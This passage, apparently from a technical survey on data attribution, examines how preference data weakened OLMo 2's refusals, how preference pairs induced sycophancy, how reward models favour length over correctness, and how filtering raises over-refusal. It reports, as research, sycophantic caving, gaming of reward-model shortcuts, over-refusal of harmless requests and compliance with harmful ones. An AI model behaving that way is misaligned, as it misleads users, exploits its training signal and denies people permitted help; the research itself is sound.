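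It is unclear whether attribution caused the improvement. The researchers trained each version only once and did not test removing the same number of pairs at random. The filtered sets also had a different balance of refusals and helpful answers, and training on fewer refusals would probably reduce over-refusal regardless of which ones were removed. The reviewer might also have spotted many of the bad pairs just by reading them. Randomly removing pairs to reach the same balance, and using a reviewer who doesn't see the attribution results, would separate these explanations. Habibi and colleagues call for random controls and more training runs, and recommend the method as a way to choose pairs for human review.

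### Reweighting and rewriting

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) included the random controls in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They used standard influence functions to find the 2.5% of SFT examples that should most strengthen or weaken a behavior, then either deleted them, counted them twice, or kept the prompts and rewrote the answers. They then retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order.

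The main test was abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Across four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, deleting fine-tuning examples or counting them twice had weak and unstable effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Rewriting the answers to abstain made models abstain more, and rewriting them to be confident made models abstain less. These changes were much larger than with randomly chosen prompts.

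The researchers repeated the experiment for refusals in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The table shows scores on two sets of harmful requests, with higher scores being safer. The "selected" examples are those rated most helpful for refusal using influence functions.

| Change to the examples | WildJailbreak, selected | WildJailbreak, random | HarmBench, selected | HarmBench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
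| None | 79.2 | 79.2 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Deleted | 78.4 | 76.3 | 82.5 | 80.6 |
| Counted twice | 77.9 | 79.3 | 81.6 | 85.3 |
| Answers rewritten as refusals | 88.0 | 79.5 | 85.9 | 84.4 |
| Answers rewritten to comply | 33.4 | 34.6 | 41.6 | 63.1 |

Counting the selected examples twice lowered both scores slightly, though it should have made the model safer. Deleting the selected examples did less damage than deleting random ones. Rewriting them as refusals raised the WildJailbreak score by 8.8 points, while the same change to random examples raised it by 0.3. Rewriting answers so that they complied, however, lowered the WildJailbreak score about as much with random examples as with selected ones.

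The safer model may also have refused more harmless prompts. Its XSTest score fell from 51.6 to 25.2, which Luo and colleagues attribute to this over-refusal. But the score also fell to 25.2 when the selected answers were rewritten to comply, and the score on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts rose from 64.4 to 76.4 with the added refusals. Over-refusal alone doesn't explain either result, so it is unclear how much over-refusal increased.

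Rewriting an example can matter even when deleting it does not, probably in part because the model can still learn what the deleted example taught from other examples, while a new answer to the same prompt teaches it something the rest of the data don't. Luo and colleagues also found that the selected prompts tended to concern unanswerable questions, but that many of the original answers did not abstain. The prompts were therefore relevant to the behavior, and their answers left room for change. When the researchers instead chose the prompts that the model represented as most unanswerable, rewriting the answers to abstain had much less effect, probably because many of those answers abstained already. Bayesian influence functions, which average over many models near the trained one, also indicated that the rewritten answers favored abstention more than the originals did.

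Rewriting answers is the more useful result for improving a model. Its success shows that a prompt is a good place to teach a behavior, but not that the original example taught that behavior to the existing model. The weak effect of deleting examples therefore matters more for explaining a model.

Some behaviors may not come from a small set of training examples. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that removing 60,000 preference pairs, selected by a probe that compares activations, did not reduce sycophancy. Either the probe selected the wrong pairs or the cause is spread over much of the data, and the paper favors the second explanation.

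### When the model writes its own training data

Attribution is even harder in reinforcement learning, where the model generates the answers it learns from and those answers change as it trains. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested existing methods on a behavior with a known cause. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was first given ten examples that linked the made-up word "frobnitz" to the made-up reply "QZXBT". Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, some answers that contained the reply received a bonus. A good attribution method should identify the answers that received the bonus.

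In an earlier, closely matched setup, Nautiyal retrained a model without these answers. The rate of the planted reply fell by 15 to 35 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of randomly chosen answers had no effect.

The attribution methods found the training steps in which the model learned a lot, whatever it was learning. Their precision was about 0.4, compared with 0.09 for chance, but a control that ranked steps only by the size of their gradient did about as well, and matched or beat the best attribution method in two of three runs. This happened because the training algorithm compares several answers to the same prompt and learns only when their rewards differ. The bonus created such differences, so steps with bonuses had larger gradients. Among the steps that took place while the bonus was active, every method was close to chance.

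Nautiyal next scored individual answers, using new ones sampled from saved versions of the model, and measured how often a method ranked an answer with the planted reply above one without it, where 0.5 is chance. After a correction for each answer's fluency, three training runs with identical settings gave 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63. A fresh sample from the second run's model gave 0.53, which is no longer clearly better than chance. A study that used one run and one sample could therefore have found either that the method beat chance or that it didn't.

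In all three runs, however, the gradient from the planted reply's tokens pointed in a similar direction to a target built from real answers containing that reply. Nautiyal suggests that the signal gets lost when a method averages over a whole answer, as Pan and colleagues found with long harmful answers. Scoring individual words or phrases may therefore work better than scoring complete answers. But the planted reply is a single invented token, while a behavior such as sycophancy can be spread across everything the model writes.

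## Preference data that weakened refusals in OLMo 2

Researchers often test attribution methods on causes they planted themselves, like the made-up reply in Nautiyal's experiments. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), a study by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri with the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a safety failure that nobody planted. They found that preference training had weakened refusals in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

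The failure occurs when a harmful request includes a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. After SFT, the model refuses these requests. After DPO, it complies with many of them, though it still refuses the same requests without the formatting instruction. For one request, the SFT version never complied, while the DPO version complied in 95 of 100 sampled answers with a word limit and in none without one.

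### A natural test of attribution

To measure the failure, the researchers took 120 prompts of this kind from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. They sampled 100 answers to each prompt, and GPT-5-mini judged which were harmful. They had first noticed the behavior in this collection, so results on these prompts may overstate how common it is. But after DPO, harmful answers also increased on a separate set of more naturally worded prompts, and the increase was even larger in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

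Standard safety tests showed little sign of the problem. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper that introduced the models, reports an average safety score of 94.6 for the 7-billion-parameter model after SFT, 93.7 after DPO and 93.3 in the final version. A failure that occurs only when the prompt includes a formatting instruction will hardly affect the average if few test prompts include one.

Ai2 published both versions of the model and the preference pairs it used to train one into the other. Only DPO separates the two versions, so the cause must lie in that stage, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat it with altered pairs. Leon Bergen, a Goodfire researcher, described the same advantage in later work with Olmo 3, saying that his team could change one component and compare the result with the official versions instead of guessing (Ai2, 2026). But because the weakening arose naturally,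 nobody knows in advance which pairs are responsible, so researchers have to test any ranking of the pairs by retraining the model.

### How a harmful answer can win

The preference data came from a pool of 20 language models. Several of them answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following, but not for harmlessness. The answer with the highest average rating became the chosen response, and the rejected response was drawn at random from the rest.

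This could favor compliance. In a hypothetical case, a polite refusal that ignores a word limit might score 2, 5, 5 and 1 out of 5, an average of 3.25. A harmful answer of the right length might score 5, 4, 4 and 5, an average of 4.5, and become the chosen answer.

DPO then trains on the contrast between the two answers. Its loss for one pair is

−log σ( β · [ log p(chosen)/p₀(chosen) − log p(rejected)/p₀(rejected) ] )

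Here p is an answer's probability under the model being trained, and p₀ is its probability under the SFT model. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that scales the contrast. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. If the chosen answer complies with a harmful request and the rejected one refuses, training makes compliance more likely.

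### Matching a change in behavior to training pairs

Goodfire's method represents both the change in behavior and each training pair as a difference between activations. The researchers used Grok 4, a language model from xAI, to write 8,000 harmful requests, and added one to three formatting instructions to each. They kept the 150 prompts for which the SFT model's answers were all harmless and the DPO model gave some harmful answers with the formatting instructions but none without them.

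For each of these prompts, they ran the DPO model's harmful answer and the SFT model's refusal through the SFT model. They averaged the activations at layer 20 over the tokens of each answer, then subtracted the refusal's average from the harmful answer's to get the prompt's behavior difference vector. Goodfire calls the mean of the 150 vectors the probe, although it is a direction and not a trained classifier like the linear probes in earlier sections.

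A training pair gets a datapoint difference vector in the same way, as the SFT model's average activations for the chosen answer minus those for the rejected one. With b for the probe and d for the pair's vector, the score is their cosine similarity:

score = (b · d) / (|b| |d|)

Suppose activations have only two dimensions. The first measures how far an answer complies, and the second measures how vivid its style is. If the DPO answer is at (5, 4) and the SFT refusal is at (1, 1), their difference, b, is (4, 3), with length 5.

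| Training pair | Chosen | Rejected | Difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen complies, rejected refuses | (4, 2) | (1, 2) | (3, 0) | 0.8 |
| Chosen refuses, rejected complies | (1, 2) | (4, 2) | (−3, 0) | −0.8 |
| Both comply, chosen is more vivid | (4, 4) | (4, 2) | (0, 2) | 0.6 |

Neither answer in the last pair is a refusal, but the pair still scores fairly high because the DPO answer was also more vivid than the SFT refusal. The probe contains every average difference between the two versions' answers, including differences of style. The score also ignores the size of a pair's difference, so (6, 0) would get the same 0.8 as (3, 0).

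The score resembles Kowal and colleagues' fast approximations of influence, which gives some reason to expect that a match in activations predicts the effect of training. Goodfire also checked the probe directly by adding it to the SFT model's activations. This made the model comply with many more harmful requests that had a formatting instruction, but hardly any more of those without one. The researchers tried layers 16 to 26, and layers 19 and 20 worked best. They used the same 120 prompts for this check and the later retraining tests, so the choice of layer may slightly favor the probe.

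### What the ranking sorted

Goodfire scored about 378,000 pairs. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* lists 377,700 prompts for the 13-billion-parameter model and 366,700 for the 7-billion one, so Goodfire may have used the larger model's set. The retraining comparisons would still be fair, because the baseline used the same pairs.

The top-ranked pairs mostly involve harmful or explicit requests, often with detailed instructions on tone and format. The chosen answer complies and the rejected one refuses. The five highest-scoring pairs, with scores from 0.57 to 0.59, involve requests for crude comedy, sexual fiction and ridicule of a public figure's looks. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, with scores down to −0.63, the chosen answer refuses and the rejected one complies.

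Some of those low-ranked refusals look like mistakes. In one, the model declines to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show, and in another, a scene with a crossdressing character. The ranking therefore seems to depend much more on whether a pair favors complying or refusing than on whether the request is harmful. This fits Joad and colleagues' finding that refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rise together. Cleaning the data by this score could therefore increase over-refusal.

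### Removing pairs and swapping labels

The researchers removed the highest-ranked pairs, reran DPO from the SFT version, and compared the result with the model trained on the full data. Removing 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the total, cut the harmful response rate on the 120 prompts by 63%, considerably more than removing 30,000 at random. Keeping those 30,000 pairs but swapping their chosen and rejected labels instead cut the rate by 78%.

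If every pair pushed the model by a fixed amount, swapping would have twice the effect of removal, because it replaces a push toward compliance with an equal push toward refusal. Doubling the 63% reduction from removal would eliminate the behavior, but over a fifth of it remained after swapping. The effects of the pairs evidently aren't simply additive, and some of the behavior may come from pairs further down the ranking.

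Goodfire takes the success of swapping as a sign that many pairs were mislabeled. The top pairs support this, since several reward compliance where a refusal would have been reasonable. But the 78% figure adds little support. Swapping creates up to 30,000 new examples that teach the model to refuse, which would probably make it refuse more even if the original labels had been right. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) reports a related result for Olmo 3. Training on a small preference set with all its labels flipped changed the model's values more clearly than training on the original labels did, and values associated with refusal rose.

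The side effects were small on the tests the researchers used. Removing pairs didn't noticeably affect mathematics or instruction-following, but swapping labels slightly lowered the mathematics score. Over-refusal on XSTest rose slightly with both methods. These tests can't measure everything the model lost, because the removed pairs also contained lessons about humor, fiction and following detailed instructions.

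In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) describe ways to train on such pairs without teaching the model the unwanted behavior. One is reward shaping, which replaces an answer's reward r with r − λs, where s measures how strongly the answer expresses the unwanted concept and λ sets the size of the correction. Training then no longer rewards an answer for expressing that concept but can still reward its other qualities. In tests with planted traits, such as overconfidence, reward shaping suppressed broad traits more consistently than deleting the tokens that expressed them.

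### The judge and the gradient method

Goodfire compared its probe with two other ways of ranking the pairs. One used the difference between GPT-5-mini's toxicity ratings for the two answers in each pair. The other was LESS, a gradient-based approximation of influence, which the researchers adapted to DPO. The probe gave the largest reduction when they removed 30,000 pairs, but both alternatives did better when they removed 3,000, the smallest number tested. One possible reason is that many of the probe's top few thousand pairs resemble those at the very top, which are more crude or sexual than dangerous.

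Scoring the whole dataset took about 12 processor-hours with the probe, or roughly $30. The gradient method took 128 processor-hours, or $320, and the judge cost $500. These figures exclude the cost of building the probe. To find the 150 prompts, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 8,000 requests, with and without formatting, from two versions of the model. GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million answers, over four times as many as the judge scored in the preference data. The gradient method shares this cost because it used the same prompts. The judge doesn't need them, so the probe is cheapest for someone who already has examples of the failure.

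The ranking of the methods can also change with the data. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model. The rate fell to 0% with a language model as judge, 2.7% with a trained probe, 6.1% with a method based on activation differences and 12.2% with EK-FAC, compared with 13.9% when they removed 6,000 examples at random. A judge that reads the examples has an advantage when bad advice is easy to recognize.

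Rosser and Lee's main experiment suggests that refusal is unusually easy to trace. They trained a version of Olmo 3 on 25,000 SFT examples and tried to filter out seven behaviors, including bold formatting, a liberal lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% or 25% of examples ranked highest for a behavior rarely worked better than removing examples at random, except for refusal. Training only on coding problems produced many of the other behaviors but did not increase refusals. Refusals increased when the quarter of examples ranked highest for refusal was added back. The other behaviors may already have been part of the assistant role that the model learned before SFT, so that almost any chat data would bring them out.

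### From single pairs to the models that wrote them

The researchers knew which of the 20 models wrote each answer in the OLMo 2 preference data. For each model, they calculated what share of its chosen answers fell in the top 3,000 pairs. They then dropped every pair with an answer from any of the four models with the highest shares. This cut the harmful response rate by 84% without significantly changing mathematics performance.

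This removes much more data than the first test. If the 20 models had contributed equally, dropping four would remove about 37% of the pairs, since the chance that neither answer comes from those four is 16/20 × 15/19, or 63%. The 84% is the best of four results. The researchers ranked the pairs in four ways, two with the judge and two with versions of the probe, and each ranking picked a different set of four models. The most effective set came from a version of the probe that compared each pair with all 150 behavior vectors and kept the highest similarity. Because the choice of models depends so much on the ranking, it is hard to attribute the weakened refusals to four particular models. Dropping random sets of four would show how much of the 84% comes from choosing the right ones.

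Which model wrote the answers can matter even when no individual pair looks suspicious. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* examines a part of Olmo 3's preference data in which Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gives in to a user's pushback 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. After DPO on these pairs, the rate at which Olmo 3 abandoned correct answers under pushback rose from about 12% to 35%. When the chosen and rejected labels were swapped, the rate was 0.6%. Across 15 trained models, the logarithm of the ratio between the rates at which the two answer-writing models give in explained 76% of the variation in the result.

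Almost none of the pairs in the full dataset show a user correcting a fact, and those that do contain no sycophancy. The difference between the two authors is spread across their answers. About 75,000 of the pairs were enough to produce the full effect, which helps explain why the filtering attempt mentioned earlier, which used Goodfire's method, failed to remove sycophancy. Ranking individual pairs works when a minority of them produce most of the effect, as in OLMo 2, but changing the authors works better for a trait on which they differ.

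The models that write the answers in preference data can also affect safety through their style. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six models with DPO on 10,000 safety prompts and varied only the source of the answers. The models were safest when they had written both answers themselves and a reward model had picked the better one. They were much easier to attack when a stronger model, such as GPT-4o, had written the chosen answers. In that case, a simple classifier could easily tell chosen from rejected answers, and the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. Wang and colleagues infer that the models had learned to imitate a style instead of what made an answer safe. In OLMo 2, dropping a source model removes its style along with its harmful answers, so the 84% figure doesn't separate the two causes.

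### Clusters of prompts and pairs

The probe requires examples of a known failure. To look for unknown ones, Goodfire took random prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and random training pairs, and calculated a separate behavior difference vector for each prompt. The cosine similarities form a grid with a row for each prompt and a column for each pair. Goodfire then used Ward's method to reorder the rows and columns so that similar ones are next to each other. This method repeatedly merges the two groups that add the least spread when combined.

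Blocks in the grid correspond to changes during DPO. One block contains formatting changes and another contains longer greetings. Two others involve harmful requests that the SFT model refuses and the DPO model answers. In the first, the training pairs reward compliance, as one would expect. In the second, the chosen answers refuse and the rejected ones comply, so these pairs were meant to teach the opposite of what the model learned.

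Attribution alone doesn't explain why the second group failed to prevent the change. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* makes the same point about Olmo 3. Every ranking has a top and a bottom, and finding pairs that favor a behavior doesn't show why the pairs against it had less effect. The simplest explanation would be that more pairs reward compliance, but Goodfire doesn't give counts for the two groups. In another dataset, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* found that chosen answers could be safer than the rejected ones but less safe than what the model would have written itself, and training on them made the model less safe. This can't explain why chosen answers that refuse outright had too little effect, but it might apply to other pairs meant to improve safety.

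The clusters mix requests that have formatting instructions with requests that don't, and Goodfire doesn't claim that they would have revealed the original failure. A later Goodfire method instead looks, before any DPO, for SAE features that distinguish chosen from rejected answers. *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) reports that the method's predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what models then learned. The method also found a group of pairs that rewarded fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a behavior nobody would have written a test for.

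### What happened to the original refusal

The DPO model still refuses the plain requests, so it hasn't lost the ability to refuse them. It may have learned to treat a formatting instruction as a cue to comply. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes this type of failure, in which an incidental feature of the prompt determines the model's behavior.

A general weakening of refusals could produce the same pattern, even if no training pair links formatting with compliance. Suppose a model refuses when an internal score is above 5. A plain harmful request scores 10, and adding a formatting instruction lowers this to 7, perhaps because it makes the prompt look more like an ordinary writing task, so the model refuses both. If DPO then lowers every score by 3, the plain request scores 7 and the formatted one scores 4, so the model answers only the formatted request.

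Several results favor the second explanation. Adding the probe to the SFT model without changing its weights made it comply mainly with requests that had formatting instructions. The SFT model must therefore have already processed these requests differently from those without such instructions, although it refused both. This evidence isn't decisive, because the probe might also contain a direction for following formatting instructions, which would have no effect on prompts that lack them. When the judge rated instruction-following as well as toxicity, the resulting ranking worked no better than one based on toxicity alone, which is surprising if pairs with formatting instructions were the main cause. DPO on two other preference datasets, Dolci and Tülu 3's, also increased compliance with harmful requests, many of which used a fictional setting instead of a formatting instruction.

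Removing 30,000 pairs can't separate the two explanations, because it removes both the rewards for compliance and the formatting instructions. A researcher could separate them with counterfactual data by keeping the top-ranked pairs, deleting only the formatting instructions from their prompts, and repeating DPO. If the model then refused formatted requests again, the instructions in the training prompts would be the cue. If it still complied, the rewards for compliance would be enough to weaken its refusals, and formatted requests would only reveal the weakness.

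## A reward model that confuses length with quality

When developers use a reward model instead of DPO, the chat model learns to earn high scores from it. If the reward model relies on a superficial cue, the chat model can raise its score by producing more of that cue. Length is a common one. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) tried to remove a reward model's preference for long answers by changing how much each training pair counted. This also weakened the reward model's preference for answering harmless questions over refusing them, and the researchers traced most of that damage to 2,112 training pairs.

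### Why longer answers earn higher rewards

Developers usually train a reward model with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for analyzing paired comparisons. If r is the reward an answer receives, the probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one is

P = σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The loss for the pair is −log P. If both answers get the same reward, P is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the loss rises to 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference in reward, so any feature that helps to separate chosen from rejected answers will lower it.

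Longer answers have a slight advantage. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets labeled in different ways. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, the labels came from upvotes on technical answers. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, with instructions to make one worse. The last column gives the correlation between an answer's length and its reward.

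| Dataset | Longer answer is the chosen one | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of length and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

Some preference for length is reasonable, because a longer answer often contains more information. But the correlations look much too strong for such mild imbalances, and the strongest one occurs in the dataset with the weakest imbalance. Wang and colleagues call this amplification, although correlations and imbalances measure different things. A correlation can be high even if length adds only a little reward, as long as nothing else adds much. The WebGPT model was right only 6 percentage points more often than a rule that always picks the longer answer, so it may have learned little besides length.

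Singhal and colleagues found support for this when they tracked each training pair through training. The difference in reward stayed near zero for most pairs, and the pairs with large differences mostly fit the length rule. When a model was confidently wrong, it had usually preferred the longer answer. This helps explain why an imbalance of 56% to 63% was enough for the length shortcut, while the tool-use shortcut that Yang and colleagues planted needed about 80%. Their agent could tell from the question which tool to use, but a reward model has no such easy way to judge quality.

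Balancing the data by length worked only partly. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The correlation between length and reward fell to about −0.1 on WebGPT and Stack but stayed at 0.62 on RLCD. Accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points on all three, perhaps in part because the models had less training data.

A chat model trained with such a reward model learns to write longer answers. On WebGPT, reinforcement learning raised the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, 2% of the gain in reward remained.

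Developers have since curated their data to remove this preference, and some have overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, had a language model pad correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. The padding changed the scores from all five reward models they tested. An older model rewarded it, while several newer ones penalized it and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it came with an admission of uncertainty, a superficial preference that works against honesty.

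### Testing style against correctness

To test whether a reward model prefers the better answer or just the longer one, researchers need pairs in which the longer answer is the wrong one. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) provides such pairs for 1,327 prompts. For general questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and a copy with a factual error. For mathematics and code, each pair has a correct and an incorrect attempt. For 284 harmful requests, the right answer is a refusal and the wrong one is harmful. The other 157 prompts are harmless ones from XSTest that sound alarming, for which the right answer is helpful and the wrong one is a refusal by GPT-4o, instructed to be overcautious.

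Each answer comes in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every style of the right answer with every style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which Liu and colleagues divide into three splits. The table shows how two simple rules would score.

| Split | Style of the right answer | "Prefer the richer style" | "Prefer the right content" |
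|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | longer or more formatted than the wrong answer | 100% | 100% |
| Normal | same style as the wrong answer | 50% | 100% |
| Hard | shorter or less formatted than the wrong answer | 0% | 100% |

The splits are counterfactual data, since the right and wrong answers stay the same while their style changes. The content doesn't match perfectly, because cutting an answer to a general question from about 350 tokens to 40 removes some of it, but the wrong answer stays wrong at every length.

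In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47, and adding a clause to the end of the wrong sentence raised it to 4.66. One of the best reward models of 2024 was right only 46.6% of the time on the Hard split, slightly worse than guessing.

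### Susceptibilities

RM-Bench can show that a reward model relies on style, but not which training pairs caused it. Classical influence functions could estimate this, but they require the inverse of the Hessian, which may not exist for a large network. Susceptibilities avoid the problem by comparing many models near the trained one. The term comes from physics, where it describes, for example, how strongly a material's magnetization responds to a magnetic field. *Structural Inference* (2025) applied the idea to small language models.

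The first step is to produce a set of models whose weights are close to those of the trained model. Starting from the trained weights, researchers take small training steps, add random noise to each one, and pull the weights gently back toward their starting point. They save a copy every so often. All the copies do well on the training data, but in slightly different ways. The usual algorithm is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD).

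Suppose that one training pair now receives a little extra weight, h, at the expense of all the others. Models that do badly on this pair should become rarer in the cloud. In the Bayesian theory behind the method, the share of each model changes in proportion to

exp( −c · h · (ℓ − L) )

Here ℓ is the model's loss on the pair, L is its average loss on the training data, and c is a constant that sets how closely the cloud follows the data. Let φ be any measurable property of a model, such as its loss on the Hard split. Differentiating the average of φ over the cloud with respect to h, at h = 0, gives −c times a covariance. Dividing by c gives the susceptibility:

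χ = −Cov( φ, ℓ − L )

Each model deviates from the cloud's average on both quantities, and the covariance is the product of those two deviations, averaged across the models. Here is an invented cloud of three equally common models.

| Model | Loss on the Hard split (φ) | Pair 1: ℓ − L | Pair 2: ℓ − L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The average Hard loss is 0.8, so the deviations are 0.2, 0 and −0.2. For pair 1, the deviations from its average of 0.3 are also 0.2, 0 and −0.2. The products are 0.04, 0 and 0.04, so the covariance is 0.027 and the susceptibility is −0.027. Extra weight on pair 1 should lower the Hard loss, because it makes model A rarer and model C more common. For pair 2, the products are −0.02, 0 and 0.02, so the susceptibility is zero. Extra weight on pair 2 makes model B rarer, but the average Hard loss stays the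 same because A and C also average 0.8.

Like classical influence functions, susceptibilities are reliable only for small changes. With c · h = 0.1, the susceptibility of pair 1 predicts an average Hard loss of 0.7973, and recalculating the shares with the exact formula gives the same figure. With c · h = 10, it predicts 0.53, which is impossible because no model in the cloud has a loss below 0.6. The actual average is 0.63.

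The Bayesian influence function is closely related and uses the same covariance without subtracting L. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) show that it approximately equals the classical influence function in models simple enough for the classical version to be valid. They tested it by retraining models on many random subsets of the data and comparing the predicted losses with the actual ones. It did about as well as EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used, on a small image classifier. It did worse on a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling the cloud. It was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest language models in their speed comparison, but they did not check its accuracy on those models by retraining.

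### Patterning

With several properties and many training pairs, the susceptibilities form a matrix that has one row per property and one column per pair. Each column shows how extra weight on that pair would change every property. Patterning works in the opposite direction. The researcher chooses a desired change in the properties, t, and calculates weights that should produce it:

weights = 1 + α · χ⁺ t

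Here χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix and α sets the strength of the intervention. There are far more pairs than properties, so many sets of weights would produce the same predicted change. The pseudo-inverse gives the set with the smallest sum of squared changes in weight. Suppose two pairs have susceptibilities of −0.03 and −0.01 for the Hard loss, and we want to lower that loss by 0.01. Ignoring constants, we could raise the first weight by a third or the second by 1. The pseudo-inverse raises them by 0.3 and 0.1, in proportion to each pair's effect.

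Wang and Murfet had already used this approach in the parentheses task. They also tried it on a 3-million-parameter language model, targeting the induction heads that continue repeated sequences. The susceptibilities linked these heads to certain tokens, mostly ones in repeated sequences. The researchers gave those tokens a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models for each setting. With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With higher weights they formed sooner, and models with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

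### Reweighting the data of a 9-billion-parameter model

Wang and colleagues applied patterning to a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 9B, with 74,508 preference pairs from the public Skywork collection. They sampled 400 nearby models and measured their losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits. They aimed to raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss by equal amounts, and to lower the Normal loss by half as much. The resulting weights for the pairs averaged 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.56. About 5% were negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers. They then retrained Gemma on the reweighted pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after, averaged over five runs.

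| Type of prompt | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Harmful (refusing is right) | 99.1 → 92.8 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
| Harmless (answering is right) | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |
| Overall | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |

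Overall, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy. Much of the fall on Easy occurred because the model stopped rewarding length, which had led it to correct answers there. Average accuracy hardly changed, from 66.9% to 66.4%, so the model relied less on style but did not become better at recognizing correct content. The best result was for general questions, where the gap between Easy and Hard disappeared. Nothing changed for code, where the model could barely distinguish correct from incorrect answers even when their styles matched, and still preferred the richer style.

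The weights did more than penalize length. Their correlation with the difference in word count was −0.23, so length accounts for only about 5% of their variation. Wang and colleagues also tried weights based on length alone, which brought Hard to 72.0% but lowered Easy to 46.3%. These weights also lowered the score on RewardBench 2, another benchmark for reward models, by 9.4 points, compared with 1.4 for patterning. The comparison is not quite fair, because the length rule was a much stronger intervention. It changed a pair's weight by about 2.5 for each standard deviation of length difference, more than four times the standard deviation of patterning's weights. The researchers acknowledge that they did not tune the length rule, and a milder one might do better.

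### Tracing the fall on harmless requests

The worst side effect was on harmless requests, where accuracy on Easy fell by 44.1 points. In these comparisons, the correct choice is a fuller answer over a shorter or plainer refusal. After patterning, the reward model scored the refusal higher almost half the time. Accuracy also fell by 16.8 points on Normal, where the answer and the refusal have the same style, so length isn't the only cause. Wang and colleagues did not go on to train a chat model, but one trained with these rewards could learn to refuse harmless requests.

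The researchers suspected training pairs with the same shape, so they searched the Skywork data for refusal phrases and compared the average weights.

| Training pairs | Number | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neither answer refuses | 68,510 | 0.99 |
| Only the chosen answer refuses | 2,384 | 0.96 |
| Both answers refuse | 148 | 0.88 |
| Only the rejected answer refuses | 3,466 | 0.51 |
| – chosen answer more than twice as long | 2,112 | 0.27 |
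| – chosen answer up to twice as long | 587 | 0.67 |
| – chosen answer no longer than the refusal | 767 | 1.07 |

The 2,112 pairs with a short rejected refusal and a much longer chosen answer had lost most of their weight. For 27% of them, or nearly 580 pairs, the weight was negative, so the retrained model learned from them to prefer the refusal. Length accounts for about 60% of the drop, based on an average weight of 0.56 among 10,153 pairs with equally lopsided lengths but no rejected refusal. The choice of target probably explains much of the rest. Wang and colleagues set out to raise the loss on the whole Easy split, which includes the comparisons in which a long helpful answer should beat a short refusal.

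Of these 2,112 pairs, 1,956 come from WildGuard, which also produced the WildGuardMix data for training guards. All but one of the 1,956 have prompts that WildGuard labels harmless but that imitate the elaborate framing of an attack. In one pair, a fiction writer asks how two characters could quietly put out a campfire. The chosen answer describes how, and the rejected one declines to explain.

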